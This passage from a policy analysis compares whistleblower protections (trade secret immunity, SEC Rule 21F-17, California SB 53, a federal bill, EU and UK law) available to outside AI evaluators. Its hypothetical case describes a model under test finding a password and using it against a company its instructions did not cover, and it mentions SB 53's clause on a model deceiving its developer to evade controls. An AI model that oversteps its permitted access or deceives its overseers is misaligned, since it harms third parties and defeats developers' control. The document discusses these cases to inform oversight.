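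The immunity also does not seem to cover disclosures to foreign governments. An evaluator who suspects a violation and gives CAISI a trade secret is disclosing it to a federal official, but if she gives the same secret to UK AISI, she has no clear protection under American law.

The act protects "an individual", so a staff member who writes to an attorney general in her own name qualifies, but the organisation that employs her may not. The immunity covers only claims under trade secret law, so the developer can still sue for breach of an NDA. Courts don't always enforce NDAs against people who go to the authorities. In 2017, a federal court in San Diego let a bank's former internal auditor argue that public policy protected him when he gave regulators confidential documents. But he had suspected illegal conduct, and an evaluator who reported a purely technical danger would have a weaker argument.

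Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors, or refer there to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees under the act from an employee or contractor it failed to notify.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding, and the wording of the agreement can too. In 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement it had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign, although the SEC knew of no case in which KBR had used it to stop someone from reporting.

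The rule also covers people who aren't employees. In January 2024, a JPMorgan brokerage paid $18 million because it had asked clients receiving settlements to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC first. OpenAI's published contract excerpts similarly distinguish between compelled and voluntary reports. Unless the full agreements allow voluntary reports, OpenAI would struggle to defend those agreements against an evaluator's employee who reported a securities violation. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies too, so being private doesn't exempt OpenAI.

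A developer may well violate securities law if it tells investors that tests found no serious problems when an evaluator had reported one. A model's danger is not itself a securities violation, so an evaluator who goes to the SEC should explain what the developer told investors and why her findings contradict it.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning a developer's own staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill as introduced also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

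Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. This is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OnLabor, a labour law blog, points out that the act also bars contracts that would prevent such reports, so a developer can't use a broad NDA to stop them.

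None of this covers an evaluator's staff, even if they do the same tests as the developer's employees at the next desk.

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers. The report should give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office does not have to release these reports in response to public records requests.

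SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The channel is therefore mostly for reporting accidents, while evaluators usually want to prevent them. SB 53 does not protect members of the public who use the channel from lawsuits.

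### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor. The bill covers violations of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Someone whose warning the developer has ignored is well placed to report such a failure.

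The bill covers current and former independent contractors as well as employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits a later version with adding contractors, but the original bill already included them.

The bill would still not cover most evaluators. It defines an "employer" as someone who pays the covered individual for work. A consultant hired and paid directly by a developer would qualify, so the developer couldn't end her work early because she had gone to a regulator. An employee of METR is paid by METR, so the bill would stop METR from punishing her but wouldn't stop a developer from ending METR's access. The remedies also suit employees better than nonprofits, since they include reinstatement and double back pay.

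AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the bill may not protect evaluators contracted to test frontier models. AIWI proposes amendments that would replace "covered individual" with a broader term, "covered person", and extend protection to reports about violations of state AI laws, which the bill does not cover.

Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reports that a vote to begin debating that bill failed in the Senate on July 14 by 50 to 46. Lawmakers were still negotiating its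 contents on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither bill passes with these protections before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

Congress could also weaken California's rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal law that combines employee whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state legislation. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says Anthropic has circulated a draft that would stop states from requiring AI companies to report incidents. Lau and colleagues note that Representative Lori Trahan, by contrast, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill.

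### European Union and United Kingdom law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more outsiders. EU countries must protect people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed contractors, shareholders, and staff of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They must also protect organisations connected with the person who reports, such as her employer. Cancelling a contract for services early counts as retaliation, so a developer could be breaking the law if it ended an evaluation contract because one of the evaluator's staff had gone to a regulator. It would be harder to prove that a developer had declined to sign a new contract for that reason.

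The directive also overrides NDAs in many cases. A person who follows its procedures, and reasonably believes she needs to disclose the information to reveal a breach, isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality clause or disclosing a trade secret. She may be able to go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they haven't taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She can go public sooner if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

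Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the directive to reports of infringements of the act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for these reports in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them questions through an inbox without learning who they are. A short anonymous report about a model's behaviour will be hard to check, so an evaluator with detailed logs should expect questions.

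An American nonprofit testing an American developer's model can send a report to the AI Office, but an American court might not apply European protections to an NDA governed by California law. These protections are most useful to evaluators who work in an EU country under a contract governed by that country's law.

In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects "workers", a term that covers employees and some contractors and agency staff but not shareholders or independent businesses. Workers can report a danger to someone's health or safety even if the danger breaks no law, and an agreement can't take away that right. They can go to their employer, a lawyer, or a person or body on an official list, which includes members of Parliament, and in more limited circumstances to the press. The UK has no single AI regulator to receive such reports.

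### Who each law protects

The table assumes that the report meets each law's other conditions, such as a suspected violation.

| | Employee | Individual contractor | Evaluator organisation | Investor | Unaffiliated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret immunity | Yes | Yes | Staff as individuals; organisation unclear | Individuals; a fund unclear | Yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Yes | Staff as individuals | Individuals | Yes |
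| SB 53 whistleblower rules | Safety staff only | No | No | No | No |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill (not law) | Yes | Yes, if the developer pays her | No | No | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if connected with a protected person | Shareholders who learned of the breach through work | Usually no |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes | Some | No | No | No |

The laws in the table protect investors less than the table may suggest. The fund manager in the hypothetical case can tell the SEC that the chief financial officer gave him inside information about a delayed launch, and the developer couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to stop him. But none of these laws requires the developer to keep meeting him afterwards.

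### When a danger breaks no law

A developer might release a model that its evaluator considers dangerous without breaking any law. The evaluator would then have no securities violation to report to the SEC, and the trade secret immunity would not apply because it requires a suspected violation of law.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their complaint that whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert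 organisation. They argued that employees should be free to go to the public until that existed.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. It responded to the letter by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its safety committee. The signatories sought protections for employees but not equivalent ones for outside evaluators.

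SB 53 gives employees some of what they asked for. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for their safety staff, and it protects reports of a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. But after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

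The bigger change for outsiders is that more safety failures are now illegal. The European AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. In California, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its published safety framework.

But developers write those frameworks, so they largely decide which failures can bring a penalty. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published to comply with SB 53, a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document provides for working with third parties on evaluations and stress tests of safeguards, whereas under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". An evaluator whom OpenAI ignored might be able to show that the company had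 abandoned the spirit of the older document, but have no breach of the newer one to report.

OpenAI also made promises in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. Its directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions, and a committee of its nonprofit's board can delay a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. An evaluator worried about an OpenAI model could write to the committee first. If the committee did nothing, she might have a suspected breach of the agreements to report to the attorneys general, although a court might not count such a breach as a violation of law for purposes of the trade secret immunity.

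Legislators could close the gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. Developers could object that "danger" is much vaguer than "violation of law" and that a nervous contractor might hand over their most valuable secrets on a hunch. But only officials and lawyers would receive the secrets, in confidence. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. New York already protects private employees, and some individual contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Extending the immunity seems worth the risk, particularly if it covers only the information an official needs to understand the danger.

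### The evaluator whose warning was ignored

Suppose the logistics company in the hypothetical case has changed its password, leaving only the question of whether the new model is safe to release. Three weeks after the nonprofit's warning, the developer replies that the break-in was a minor fault in the test set-up and that it plans no further tests before the launch. The nonprofit disagrees, because the model still looked for a password and used it against a company that its instructions did not cover.

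The nonprofit's NDA lets it tell the developer anything, so it should first write to the board committee responsible for such incidents. If the committee doesn't answer, the nonprofit should take the whole file to a lawyer, who can look for possible legal violations. The published safety policy requires someone to report the break-in to the committee. The nonprofit can't see the committee's minutes, but the developer's reply suggests that nobody did. If that rule is part of the developer's SB 53 framework, the nonprofit has a suspected violation of California law.

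A staff member can then write to California's attorney general in her own name. She should mark the letter confidential and ask how the office will protect it. The letter needs to cover:

- what the model did, and when
- what the nonprofit told the developer, and how the developer replied
- which rule in the safety policy the developer may have broken
- the nonprofit's own mistake with the internet connection

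She should leave out the customer records and anything about the model's design that the attorney general doesn't need. She can hold back the full logs and say that the nonprofit will produce them if the office issues a subpoena. An NDA like OpenAI's permits disclosures required by law, so the subpoena would reduce the nonprofit's contractual risk. But the developer would learn of the investigation, because the NDA lets it take part in the proceeding.

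The Office of Emergency Services is a poor fit because nobody died or was injured and the model doesn't appear to have deceived the developer. The SEC would be a better choice if the developer, which is publicly traded, has told investors that no model went beyond its permitted scope in testing. The staff member could then contact the SEC directly, and the developer couldn't lawfully use the NDA to stop her.

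CAISI's staff are more likely to understand the technical evidence and might want to test the model themselves, but CAISI isn't a regulator and can't order the developer to delay. A member of Congress could draw attention to the problem. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help assess the causes of AI incidents. The staff member should get a promise of confidentiality before giving a congressional office any trade secrets, since the immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence.

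If the lawyer finds no suspected violation, the nonprofit can say much less. It can send officials its opinion of the published safety policy and recommend that CAISI test the new model for hacking ability. It can't safely tell them it has watched the model hack a company. It might decide that the danger justifies breaching the NDA, but it should make that decision with a lawyer and know that it may have to defend the breach in court.

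The nonprofit could still be sued after a careful report to the attorney general, because it signed the NDA and the trade secret immunity may cover only the staff member. Even if a court eventually refused to enforce the NDA, the nonprofit would have to pay its lawyers until then. The immunity also does not protect the nonprofit from a negligence claim by the logistics company, and the nonprofit's letter admits the mistake that such a claim would be based on.

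Losing access is the most likely consequence, since the developer can give its next model to a different evaluator. The federal bill wouldn't change this, because the developer pays the nonprofit nothing. Other developers might also hesitate to invite an evaluator that has gone to the authorities.

The nonprofit could have reduced these risks before it started testing by negotiating a contract that let it report any serious danger confidentially to named government bodies, even if no law had been broken. The contract could also have guaranteed access for a fixed period or a set number of future models, and barred the developer from ending that access early because of such a report. These terms would give an evaluator more protection than current American law does.
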